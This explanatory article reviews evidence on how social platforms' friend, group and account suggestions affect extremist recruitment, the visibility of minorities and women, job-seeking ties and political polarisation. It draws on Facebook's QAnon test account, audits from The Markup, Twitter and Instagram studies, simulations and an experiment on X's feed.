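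### A test account called Carol

A Facebook researcher tested where the company's suggestions would lead a new user. The resulting report, *Carol's Journey to QAnon*, dates from July 2019, according to WNYC Studios' *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol*. QAnon is the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers.

"Carol Smith" was a fictional conservative American whose Facebook account began by following a few well-known or verified pages, such as those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports what happened next, based on a complaint that the whistleblower Frances Haugen filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Facebook was suggesting polarising pages within a day, conspiracy theories within two days and QAnon in less than a week.

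CBS News adds that Carol was one of three accounts, along with a liberal American and a user in India, and that all three engaged only with what Facebook recommended. This design isolates the effect of the suggestions well, because no friend invited Carol to anything and she never searched for QAnon. But it exaggerates how closely ordinary people follow suggestions. Most conservatives who follow Fox News also look at their friends' photographs and ignore much of what Facebook recommends.

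A single account also can't show how often this happens. With a hundred accounts like Carol's, the researcher could have measured how many received a QAnon suggestion and how long it took. Another hundred that engaged with suggestions at random would have shown how much the choice of clicks mattered. The test does show that someone with ordinary conservative interests could reach QAnon without looking for it, but not that such a person would believe any of it.

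A Facebook spokesperson called the test "a perfect example" of research the company does to improve its systems, and said it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon.

### The promise to stop suggesting political groups

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook tried to stop suggesting what it called civic groups, which dealt with politics and related issues. The company knew that such groups could amplify misinformation and grow faster than it could control, according to Michigan Public (2021). Input's *Internal docs show Facebook turned a blind eye to hate groups* reports that Facebook's researchers considered 70 of the 100 most active US civic groups unfit to recommend, because of problems such as hate, misinformation and bullying. A system that rewards activity would tend to recommend those groups.

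Facebook promised several times, once under oath to Congress, to stop suggesting political groups. The Markup checked this with Citizen Browser, a paid national panel of Facebook users who automatically shared data from their feeds. In January 2021, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook most often suggested to the panel were political.

Internal records in The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) show that Facebook's engineers found the causes within days. Facebook judged whether a group was political from only its last seven days of content. A group that went a week without political posts came off the list of political groups and could be suggested again, even if it was named after a candidate. About 12% of the list turned over in this way, which accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a political group among their suggestions. Servers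 and phones also stored suggestions for a day or two, so a newly listed group could remain visible.

A longer window would have prevented many of these errors. Facebook could have kept a group on the list for six months after its last political post. The drawback is that the list would also have kept groups that were only briefly political, such as a neighbourhood forum that argued about one local election and then returned to posts about lost cats.

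Later in January, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups. The Markup repeated its audit from 1 February to 1 June 2021, with 2,315 panel members and more than 460,000 suggested groups. Its reporters searched the groups' names for mentions of serving members of Congress, the president and vice-president, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and the two main parties, then removed false matches by hand. *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* reports that just under a third of the panel had received at least one suggestion for a political group.

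Facebook replied that the groups made up only 0.2% of those suggested to the panel, and that it had suggested more than three-quarters of them to just one person. Both sides' figures can be right, because a filter that lets few political groups through can still fail many users if they see enough suggestions. If the 460,000 suggestions were spread evenly, each panel member would get about 200. If 0.2% of those were for political groups, a member's chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

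Facebook had made progress, since only one of the top 100 groups was now political. The keyword search probably missed many other political groups, because it could only find those with a politician or party in their name. Most of the named examples were ordinary political groups such as Progressive Democrats of Nevada, but the reporters also found some that were more worrying. Facebook suggested a group called "Not My President" to at least three people, although it had already flagged the group for troubling content. It also suggested a militia group with 57 members that announced a coming revolution in its description. The audit recorded what Facebook suggested, but not how many people joined.

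It is unclear whether the 2021 promise still applies in December 2026. Meta's March 2025 description of Suggested Groups lists filters for rule-breaking, location, language and size, but none for politics. Meta may apply such a filter without listing it, or it may have abandoned the policy.

### Friend suggestions among Islamic State supporters

People suggestions can also help an extremist network grow by introducing its supporters to each other. *Spiders of the Caliphate* (Waters and Postings, 2018) maps 1,000 Facebook profiles that supported the Islamic State. It was written for the Counter Extremism Project, an organisation that campaigns against extremism online. Waters and Postings found the profiles by searching for recent propaganda and looking at who had praised or shared it. Between October 2017 and March 2018, they recorded 5,347 links among these profiles, which had connections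 to 96 countries. Facebook had removed 430 of the profiles by 5 March 2018.

Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* (2020) reported that Facebook had suggested supporters, propagandists and even fighters of extremist groups as friends to people who had befriended a few such profiles or, in the most extreme cases, none. Relatives of people killed in attacks by Hamas made a similar allegation in the lawsuit Force v. Facebook.

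The formulas for mutual friends would predict the first part of the claim. The mapped profiles had nearly 11 links each within the sample, so an account that befriended three supporters would have around 30 more as friends of friends, or fewer if the three had friends in common. A system that considers only links would rank the profiles shared by two or three of the supporters highest, much as it would if they were all members of a choir.

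Suggestions to an account with no such friends are harder to explain. Waters and Postings had spent months searching for Islamic State material, and Facebook may have used some of that activity to choose its suggestions. They did not set up a comparison account with different habits, and the summary of their findings doesn't give the number of suggested friends who were supporters. Their map also doesn't show which links began with a suggestion and which were between people who met in Syria or on a propaganda page. The map is good evidence that Facebook failed to remove many supporters, but weak evidence of how much its suggestions enlarged the network.

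### Suggestions, searches and invitations

People also join extremist groups because a member invites them or because they search for one. An internal Facebook report quoted by VICE found that QAnon relied on mass invitations to people with little connection to the sender. One member sent more than 377,000 invitations in less than five months.

In October 2020 Facebook limited invitations to 100 a day. Under that limit, the same member could have sent only about 15,000 in five months. The limit would hardly affect someone inviting friends to a book club, but Facebook later removed it because it had significantly slowed the growth of groups.

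Invitations and suggestions also reinforce each other. If a woman accepts an invitation to a QAnon group, Facebook can suggest the group to her friends because she is a member. Some of them may then join and invite others. An analyst who attributes each join only to the last step before it will credit the invitation for the woman and the suggestion for her friends, and will miss that each tool led to further use of the other.

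There is less evidence about searches. Someone who searches for an extremist group by name has already heard of it and probably has some sympathy for it, so suggestions are most likely to make a difference for people who have never looked. Carol was designed to be one of those people, but real users may accept such a suggestion because they already hold similar beliefs.

Joe Whittaker of Swansea University reviewed 15 studies of recommendation systems and extremist content in a collection that Saltman (2022) introduces in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs*. Technology companies founded GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Most of the studies showed that platforms can recommend extremist content, but several found that users' existing beliefs and related factors mattered too. Only three of the 15 had a control group, and researchers were able to alter the recommendations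 in only two.

The review contains little direct evidence about group or friend suggestions. Nine of the studies concerned YouTube, and the only one about Facebook was the Islamic State study. Whittaker describes that study's findings on friend suggestions as incidental. Much of the data came from the mid-2010s, before platforms began to restrict such recommendations. Reddit has kept some communities out of its recommendations since 2015, and in August 2020 Facebook adopted a similar rule for groups that were tied to violence but did not meet its criteria for a ban.

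A platform could measure the effect of its suggestions by turning them off for a random sample of users and comparing how often those users and everyone else join extremist groups. This comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because friends of the users in the sample would still receive suggestions and could invite them to groups. Turning suggestions off for whole regions or clusters of friends would reduce that problem. Only the platform can run such a test, because outsiders cannot turn off suggestions or see who joins a private group.

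## Who becomes more visible when suggestions are accepted

When a user accepts a suggestion, the platform becomes more likely to suggest the same account to other people. Suppose Twitter suggests an astronomer to a student:

1. The student follows the astronomer.
2. The student has 20 followers, who can now all reach the astronomer in two steps. She becomes a new candidate for some of them and gets a higher score for those who could already reach her through someone else.
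3. Twitter suggests her to some of the 20. If one of them follows her, that person's followers can reach her in two steps too.

An equally good astronomer with no followers yet doesn't benefit from this loop. The loop tends to slow down as an account grows, because more of its new followers' own followers already follow it.

### The launch of Who to Follow

Twitter's launch of Who to Follow gave researchers a rare chance to compare a large network with and without suggestions. The feature appeared on 30 July 2010 and reached all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after it. The number of new links users created rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused most of the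 increase.

Accounts of every size gained new followers faster than before, by roughly 15% for those with fewer than 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with 100,000 or more.

It would be natural to assume that Twitter simply suggested celebrities too often. Su and colleagues found a subtler cause. They modelled a suggestion as the end of a two-step random walk and proved that, in a network with otherwise random links:

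P(a suggestion is for account j) ≈ (followers of j) / (all links in the network)

An account with ten times as many followers therefore gets ten times as many suggestions. If people accepted them all equally often, suggestions would increase every account's following by the same percentage. Twitter's records from October 2015 show that the most popular accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than others, probably because Twitter had ranked them lower to add variety.

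Popular accounts had a larger percentage increase in their growth rate because they had been growing slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both daily rates, the larger accounts grow 50% faster and the smaller ones only 17% faster. The larger accounts probably grew slowly because they had already reached most of the people near them in the network. An account with a million followers had about ten followers of followers for each follower, while an account with 1,000 had about a thousand for each.

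Twitter users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion if the account was among the most popular. They may have recognised the name, or those suggestions may have been better. On VK, popularity was almost useless for predicting whom a user would add. People follow strangers for their posts but mostly befriend people they know, so popularity may affect acceptance less on friendship networks than on Twitter.

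The launch changed the network only modestly. The share of new links going to accounts with 10,000 or fewer followers fell from 75% to 71%. These accounts still gained more followers a day than before, about 6.7 million instead of 5.8 million, because the total number of new links had grown. But users didn't have more time to read when they followed more accounts, so a small account could gain followers and still lose some of its share of their attention.

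The study had no control group, and some users would have found the same accounts later without help. Su and colleagues also question whether growth without suggestions is the right standard of fairness. Without Twitter's suggestions, people might have used published lists of accounts to follow, which could have favoured celebrities even more.

### A network with two groups

Popularity is one reason that suggestions favour some people over others. Another is that people tend to have friends in their own group. Suppose that 20% of a network's users belong to a minority. On average, 10% of a majority user's friends are in the minority, compared with 60% of a minority user's friends. If the platform takes two random steps from a majority user, the chance of reaching a minority account is:

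0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

In the sum for a majority user, the first term covers paths through majority friends, and the second covers paths through minority friends. Minority accounts make up 15% of this user's suggestions, which is more than their share of the user's current friends but less than their share of the population. For a minority user, they make up 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, of suggestions.

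If everyone receives the same number of suggestions, 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%, or 20%, of all suggestions point to minority members, which is exactly the minority's share of the population. In this example, random two-step suggestions mix the groups a little, and neither group is underexposed.

Ranking candidates by mutual friends changes this. Suppose the network has 1,000 users with 50 friends each, and friendships are random apart from the preference for one's own group. A majority user shares an average of 2.7 friends with another majority user and 1.9 with a minority user. This small difference has a large effect at the top of the list, where only candidates with unusually many mutual friends appear. If the platform suggests the 40 candidates with the most mutual friends, minority accounts will make up only about 5% of a majority user's suggestions, compared with about 95% of a minority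 user's.

The minority's share of all suggestions then rises to about 23%, but majority users would see only a third as many minority accounts as with random suggestions, and each accepted suggestion would tend to separate the groups further. An auditor who checked only the overall share would miss this separation and conclude that ranking had helped the minority.

Real friendships are less random than this. If a majority user's five minority friends all play for the same football team, their teammates may each share those five friends with the user and rank first. Ranking by mutual friends could then suggest more minority members to the user than a random walk would.

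### Women on Instagram

The larger group can also lose visibility. In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University published a study of about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of whom were women. They had collected the data before Instagram introduced its own account suggestions. They treated likes and comments as links, then calculated which users two standard methods would suggest. The table shows results reported in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018).

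| Accounts | Women's share |
|---|---|
| All accounts in the sample | 54% |
| Linked to at least 10 people | 48% |
| Suggested at least 10 times by Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| Suggested at least 23 times by Adamic–Adar | 26% |
| Suggested at least 10 times by a two-step random walk | 30% |
| Suggested at least 12 times by a two-step random walk | 28% |

Martineau describes some of these figures as percentages of women. *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), The Morning Paper's guide to the study, describes the underlying charts as showing women's share of the accounts at each level, which also fits the numbers better.

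The cause was a small difference in behaviour. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were only 1.1 times as likely to like or comment on women's photos as on men's. Men's accounts therefore received slightly more than their share of links. A method that follows two links in a row can compound that advantage, because well-connected men are also more likely to lead to other men.

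The table probably overstates the algorithms' effect, because far fewer accounts would receive ten suggestions than have ten links, and women's share was already lower among the most popular accounts. But Stoica and colleagues proved, in a model of a growing network, that the disadvantaged group gets a smaller share of links with suggestions than without them. According to The Morning Paper, they concluded that the algorithms amplify an existing bias rather than create one.

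The imbalance remained when the researchers accounted for how much people posted, though this doesn't measure the quality of their photos. One reader objected that men's photos might have been better. That could explain why men received more likes, but the suggestion methods didn't use the photos. The researchers didn't measure how many users would have accepted the suggestions or study what Instagram's own system did later.

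### When a minority gains and when it loses

In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues looked at a single round of suggestions and found that homophily strongly affected which group became more visible. To study what happens as users keep accepting suggestions, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 rounds in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*. They used a network of 500,000 accounts from Tuenti, once known as the Spanish Facebook, and altered some links and group labels to create networks with different minorities. In each round, a fifth of the users received three suggestions and accepted about one.

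Minorities that favoured their own members appeared in more than their share of suggestions, and with some methods their share of suggestions kept growing. A minority whose members mostly followed the majority appeared in less than its share. SALSA, the algorithm behind Twitter's early suggestions, changed the groups' exposure much more than Adamic–Adar did.

A minority group's gain in exposure often went to very few of its members. In one network, the best-connected 1% of minority accounts received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. Adamic–Adar spread suggestions more widely, but 20% of accounts still received 75% of the exposure. A group can therefore look well represented even though its typical member is rarely suggested to anyone.

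Ferrara and colleagues tested five methods of suggesting accounts on artificial networks of 1,000 accounts, varying how strongly each group preferred its own members. In each of 30 rounds, every user followed one suggested account and dropped another link at random, which kept the number of links constant. They measured visibility as the minority's share of the 10% of accounts ranked most important by PageRank. The table shows the general pattern for personalised PageRank, Twitter's method and a simple count of two-step paths when the minority was 30% of users.

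| Preferences at the start | Effect on the minority |
|---|---|
| Both groups mainly prefer the other group | Loses visibility |
| Both strongly prefer their own group, to the same degree | Loses visibility |
| Both prefer their own group, the minority more strongly | Can gain links and visibility |
| Only one group prefers its own members | Little change |

The second row may not conflict with Fabbri and colleagues' finding that the minority gained even when both groups favoured their own members, because the two studies measured preference differently. In the Tuenti network in question, both groups sent 90% of their links to their own members. At those rates, two random steps would reach the minority 37% of the time, averaged over all users, although it was only 30% of the population.

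Ferrara and colleagues instead gave both groups the same strength of preference. A small group has fewer members to choose from, so the same preference keeps a smaller share of its links within the group. At a setting of 0.8, and if all accounts are equally popular, majority users send about 90% of their links to their own group and minority users about 63%. Two random steps would reach the minority about 24% of the time, which is less than its share of users. The studies are therefore compatible. With methods of this kind, a minority tends to gain if its share of links received is larger than its share of users, and to lose if it is smaller.

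*Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) reports that in networks growing without suggestions, minorities could do worst when people had a moderate preference for their own group. When the preference was stronger, minorities did better because their members linked to one another more.

Of the other two methods in Ferrara and colleagues' test, one suggested people who followed the same accounts as the user. It often reduced the visibility of minorities that preferred their own members more strongly than the majority preferred its own. The other, node2vec, compared embeddings and caused smaller changes. It was also the only method that spread followers more evenly over time, as the other four favoured accounts that already had many. Newer platforms use embeddings heavily, but their models also learn from users' responses, so they may well behave differently from node2vec.

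These simulations isolate causes that researchers can't separate on a live platform, but they leave out much of human behaviour. The simulated users accepted suggestions regardless of the suggested person's group, and the networks gained links only through suggestions. If majority users tend to reject minority accounts, suggesting more of those accounts may do little to make the minority more visible.

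### Which links lead to jobs

Being suggested to the right people can have financial value. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* describes experiments in which LinkedIn's engineers, while adjusting People You May Know, randomly varied how many suggestions members saw and how many were for strong or weak ties. Moderately weak ties, meaning links to people with some shared connections, helped members most in changing jobs. The strength of a tie depended on the proportion of mutual to non-mutual connections, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*.

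The random variation mattered because people often add acquaintances while looking for a new job, so some job changes that a simple comparison would attribute to those acquaintances would have happened anyway.

Bojinov, Rajkumar and colleagues, who include members of the research team, suggest in *Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job?* (2023) that people linked by moderately weak ties belong to different circles and hear different news, but still know enough about each other's field for that news to be useful. According to MIT News, the experiments suggest that weaker ties are more useful than close contacts in the job market, particularly in more digital industries. Some scholars had argued the opposite.

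This is a problem for a platform that ranks suggestions by mutual friends, because the candidates with the most mutual friends are usually the user's strongest ties. The platform may get more acceptances but leave out the contacts who would help most in a job search. In the two-group example, this ranking also removed most suggestions between the groups. If most hiring managers belong to the majority, minority users could miss job leads. We can't estimate the size of that loss from LinkedIn's experiments, because they varied the strength of ties and not the group of the person suggested.

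### Why correcting each list may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give each group its fair share of every list of suggestions. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, tested this in a simulation. Three of the four researchers worked at LinkedIn when they did the study. Their rule required equal average exposure:

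(exposure of group A) / (members of A) = (exposure of group B) / (members of B)

A suggestion near the top of the list counted for more exposure than one further down, because people pay more attention to it.

The simulated network had 1,000 members, 65% of them in the majority. Majority members began with about 34 connections on average and minority members with about 26, a gap of 30%. Without correction, the gap doubled to 60% after 2,500 steps, and majority members received 75.5% of the exposure. The equal-exposure rule reduced their share of exposure to 66.3%, very close to their 65% share of members. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly, and the average minority member finished with just 2.1 more connections than without the rule.

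The rule equalised how often people appeared in lists, but not how often others accepted them. So Akpinar and colleagues tried a second rule, which equalised the expected number of connections that each group gained by appearing. It worked as intended, and majority members made up 65.4% of the suggested people who gained a connection. But they received 68.7% of all new connections, counting both people in each pair.

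The remaining difference came from the people who received the suggestions. Since the average for the two sides was 68.7%, about 72% of the connections must have gone to majority members who were looking at suggestions. In the simulation, members with larger networks saw suggestions more often and accepted more of them. Changing which people are suggested can't correct for this. A platform could show more suggestions to less active members, though many might find this annoying.

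A simpler mathematical model shows how acceptance limits the first rule. Suppose the minority is 35% of members, and people accept a suggestion from their own group 70% of the time and from the other group 30% of the time. In the model, the minority has about 32.2% of all connections in the long run. Equal exposure raises this to 33.3%, which closes less than half of the gap to 35%.

Akpinar and colleagues proved that, in this model, a correction can close the gap completely if it changes with the network. At each step, the platform adjusts its suggestions so that a newcomer has exactly a 35% chance of connecting to a minority member. They also point out that suggesting only people from the user's own group would equalise the averages. This would separate the groups entirely, so equal network size is a poor aim by itself.

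Short trials can also mislead a platform about whether a change is fair. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) found in simulations that friend-of-friend suggestions could make connections more equal at first and substantially less equal later. A two-week test might therefore lead a platform to adopt a system that increases inequality over several years. Some effects in the simulations also lasted after the suggestions stopped, because the links they had created continued to influence whom people met.

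*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes handling these time scales separately. A fast controller would rank each list, while a slower process would set the exposure target the controller has to meet. The paper discusses recommender systems in general and warns that no fairness correction helps in every system. The results for minorities support that warning, since extra exposure could help a group that receives too few suggestions but would add to the advantage of one that already receives too many.

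To apply any of these corrections, a platform has to know or guess which group each person belongs to. This creates privacy and legal problems, especially for traits that people have chosen not to disclose. More exposure is also unwelcome to some people, such as the performer who deleted her private account after Facebook suggested it to her fans.

Small groups are hard to assess even when the platform has the data. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors should use statistical tests instead of fixed thresholds, because fixed thresholds often raise false alarms for small groups. Suppose a platform has 20 members from a particular minority, and each has a 20% chance of being among the most-suggested accounts. An auditor would expect to find four of them in that group, but would find two or fewer about 21% of the time by chance.

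## Filter bubbles and political polarisation

Critics who blame friend suggestions for political division usually combine three claims: that suggestions lead users to follow people who agree with them, that users with such networks see fewer opposing views, and that seeing fewer opposing views makes people more extreme or more hostile. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone who follows only fellow conservatives may still read many liberal posts because friends share them to mock them. Someone may also read only posts from their own side for years without changing their views.

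An echo chamber is a group whose members share a view and keep repeating it to one another. A filter bubble forms when an algorithm's choices narrow what a user sees. Duskin and colleagues point out that algorithms are only one possible cause of echo chambers, since people also seek out views they already hold.

### How suggestions could split a network

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated users who never chose friends by opinion. When the platform suggested people with whom they shared many friends, the network could still divide into communities with opposing views.

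Dantas Franco and colleagues later built a broader model that includes this one as a special case. In their version, each user has an opinion on a single topic. Zero is neutral, positive numbers are one side and negative numbers the other. Each round of the simulation has three steps:

1. The platform suggests a new friend to each user, who always accepts.
2. The user drops one existing friend at random, because people can only pay attention to so many others.
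3. Once everyone has had a turn, all the users update their opinions at the same time.

The rule for updating the opinion x of user i is:

new xᵢ = γ × xᵢ + K × (average of tanh(α × xⱼ) over i's friends j)

The first term makes opinions fade. With γ at 0.99, a user's opinion moves 1% closer to neutral each round if her friends have no influence on it. The second term pulls the user towards the side her friends are on. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of a friend with a very extreme opinion. Dantas Franco and colleagues set K at 0.1 and α at 0.3, which keeps opinions between −10 and 10.

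Suppose a user has four friends whose opinions stay at 5 or −5. If all four are at 5, her own opinion will eventually settle at about 9.1. If three are at 5 and one is at −5, hers will settle at about 4.5, half as strong. If they are evenly divided, hers will settle at zero.

The platform chooses each suggestion at random, but with unequal odds. A candidate's chance of being suggested is proportional to:

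(mutual friends × (1 − 2ε) + ε)^η

The exponent η controls how much mutual friends matter. If η is 0, every candidate has the same chance. If η is 1, someone with four mutual friends is about four times as likely to be suggested as someone with one, and if η is 3, about 64 times as likely. The small number ε gives people with no mutual friends some chance too, but with ε at 0.01 and η at 3, a candidate with one mutual friend is still about a million times as likely to be suggested as a candidate with none.

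A high η divides the network because links between communities disappear faster than the platform replaces them. Suppose two friends belong to different circles and each has ten friends. If both drop a friend at random every round, their friendship has about a 12% chance of surviving ten rounds. Once it ends, the platform usually suggests someone from the user's own circle instead. Two people in the same circle still have many friends in common after their friendship ends, so the platform may well suggest them to each other again.

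Each circle then forms its opinion separately. With these settings, a connected network that doesn't change, or changes at random, always reaches agreement and is equally likely to settle on either side. If a network breaks into five isolated circles, each equally likely to settle on either side, the chance that all five end up on the same side is one in 16.

In this model, however, a population that agrees ends up with extreme opinions, close to 10 or −10. Polarisation here means the spread of opinions, so a network in which everyone holds the same extreme view has none. Suggestions can therefore increase polarisation in the model simply by preventing one extreme view from spreading to everyone.

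Santos and colleagues also considered what happens when some users move closer to people on the other side and others move further away. In that case, linking people with few mutual friends made opinions more moderate.

The model assumes two of the critics' three claims. Its users hear from all their friends equally and, in the basic version, always move towards their friends' side. The simulation is therefore evidence only about how suggestions change networks and what would follow if influence worked this way.

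### Do other models agree?

Suggestions also tended to make networks more tightly knit in other simulations. All five methods that Ferrara and colleagues tested created more closed triangles, although node2vec, which compares embeddings, did so more slowly than the others.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reached a similar result with a different model of opinion, an adaptive voter model, in which people can copy a neighbour's opinion or change whom they are linked to. The network tended to split in two when users could link to anyone who shared their opinion. When they could link only to friends of friends, it broke into many smaller pieces and ended up more polarised.

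Simulations by Cinus and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Duskin and colleagues, showed that friend suggestions can add significantly to echo chambers, but only if the network is sufficiently homophilous to begin with. Similarly, in the two-group example in the previous section, ranking by mutual friends separated the groups only because people already tended to befriend members of their own group.

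Santos and colleagues' network didn't need this head start because their simulated users influence each other so reliably that any separate circle comes to agree. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, a review of the modelling research, reports that Mäs and Bischofberger also found that whether personalisation polarised their simulated users depended largely on how they assumed people influence one another.

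Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, used real Twitter networks but simulated users' opinions, which moved towards the average of those around them. Some ways of suggesting accounts increased polarisation and others reduced it. Because the opinions were simulated, these results don't settle whether account suggestions polarise real users.

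### An audit of Twitter's suggestions

Duskin and colleagues tested Twitter's Who to Follow suggestions during the 2022 US midterm elections. They described their study as the first audit of how these suggestions affect echo chambers on the live platform. They created 20 accounts, two for each candidate in five close Senate races, and each account began by following its candidate.

One account in each pair used Twitter's suggestions to find new accounts to follow. Twice a day it followed everyone in the Who to Follow box on the home page, refreshed the page and repeated this, adding four to six accounts each time. The other account did not use the suggestions. Twice a day it took the latest 200 posts from the accounts it followed and followed six of the people reposted in them, favouring those who appeared most often.

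The researchers also sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate. In total, 928 remained after some accounts had closed, gone private or been suspended. Each test account stopped following new accounts once it followed as many as the median real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

Duskin and colleagues classified an account as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of the election posts it shared came from prominent accounts on that side, and as neutral otherwise. Separately, they searched everything the followed accounts posted in election week for false or misleading claims about the election. The table gives the averages.

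| First account followed | How the network grew | Followed accounts on the candidate's side | Misleading posts, as a share of all posts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 0.076% |
| Democrat | Reposts | 51% | 0.065% |
| Democrat | Real users' choices | 47% | 0.11% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 20% | 0.21% |
| Republican | Reposts | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real users' choices | 43% | 0.62% |

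Accounts that relied on Twitter's suggestions ended up with the least partisan networks. The difference was largest for those that started with a Republican, two of which eventually followed more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. In election week, these accounts could have seen about 102 misleading posts on average, compared with 1,439 for accounts that also started with a Republican but grew through reposts. Among accounts that started with a Democrat, the method of growth made little difference to how many misleading posts they could have seen.

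The suggested accounts were nevertheless closely linked to one another. For accounts that started with a Democrat, 18% of the possible follows among the suggested accounts existed, compared with 7% among those found through reposts. Follows between suggested accounts were also more often mutual. These networks were less politically uniform than the others, even though researchers often treat dense, mutual links as signs of an echo chamber. This weakens any argument that infers political isolation directly from tightly knit networks, which Santos and colleagues' model also produces.

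But a less partisan network doesn't necessarily contain more opponents. Duskin and colleagues report that the accounts using suggestions had the highest proportion of cross-party links, as measured by a standard index. Five of the index's six average values match what one would get by counting every neutral account as a member of the other party. Some of the added diversity may therefore have come from accounts that seldom discuss elections, such as those of sports stars and comedians. Twitter tended to suggest popular accounts, which would fit this explanation, but the researchers couldn't establish why its suggestions were so mixed.

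The sample was also small, with five test accounts in each group and complete data for only four in one of them. Each account started with a single follow, so chance suggestions in the first few days may have shaped everything that followed. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Many real users are nearly as quiet, but those who do like or post give the platform more evidence of their politics. Real users also don't accept every suggestion. A conservative offered a mixture of journalists, actors and conservative activists may follow only the activists. The networks of real followers were more partisan than those built from suggestions and, on the Republican side, much less partisan than those built from reposts. This suggests that users' own choices matter a good deal.

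### Sorting without suggestions

The test accounts that followed reposted users became the most partisan, although they used no suggestions. People share posts from their own political side, so someone who finds new accounts through reposts will mostly find people on that side too. Removing Who to Follow from Twitter could therefore have made some users' networks more partisan, if those users had relied on reposts instead.

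In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a very simple platform where language models with political identities could post, repost and follow each other. The simulated users still formed partisan echo chambers, and a small number of accounts gained most of the influence. This is weaker evidence than the audit because language models may exaggerate how partisan people are when told to play a Democrat or a Republican. Both studies nevertheless suggest that reposts and follows are a source of division.

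*People unknowingly group themselves together online, fueling political polarization across the US* (2021), a summary of research from Princeton University, describes another model in which users sort themselves into polarised networks without meaning to. A platform therefore can't attribute all the sorting in its network to suggestions, even if most of its links are between people who agree. Suggestions may still be harmful.

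### From the accounts people follow to the posts they see

On Facebook, following mostly like-minded accounts has a moderate effect on how like-minded a typical user's feed is. The median user got just over half of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that probably shared their politics, according to an interview about the research in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. That figure covers everything these sources posted, including non-political posts such as birthday photographs.

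The best causal evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a summer 2023 experiment that 4,965 US users completed. At the time, X offered a chronological feed, which showed only posts from followed accounts, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

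The experiment tested X's feed and did not change its people suggestions, but it is relevant because the feed introduced users to accounts they then chose to follow. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase in the political activists people followed came entirely from conservative activists. Switching did not significantly change whether people followed liberal accounts.

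These follows then changed what people would have seen without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two groups' chronological feeds after the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, and conservative activists supplied 28% more. The comparison used the small group who had installed a browser extension, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it shows that even a short period of new follows can noticeably change a feed.

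The new follows also seem to last. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, 10.0% of those who switched it off followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 9.8% of those who kept it on. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that users continue to follow the accounts they found through the algorithm. They inferred this by comparing the two groups. They collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey, so they could not track whether individual users kept or dropped each account.

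If users also keep the follows they make from people suggestions, a platform that tests the effect of these suggestions by switching them off should do so for new users, because existing users would still have the links that earlier suggestions created.

X's algorithm showed Democrats somewhat more political posts from the other side than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their algorithmic feed and 5.4% in their chronological one, although both feeds were still overwhelmingly liberal. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share was 54.2% in the algorithmic feed and 52.4% in the chronological one. With activists' posts, the algorithm favoured the user's own side more strongly.

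### From posts to opinions

X's algorithm changed people's opinions without making them more polarised. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

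Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on which party people supported, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The average view moved in one direction, but opinions polarise only if the two sides move apart. Republicans and independents appeared to account for most of the movement, although the sample was too small to be sure once it was divided by party.

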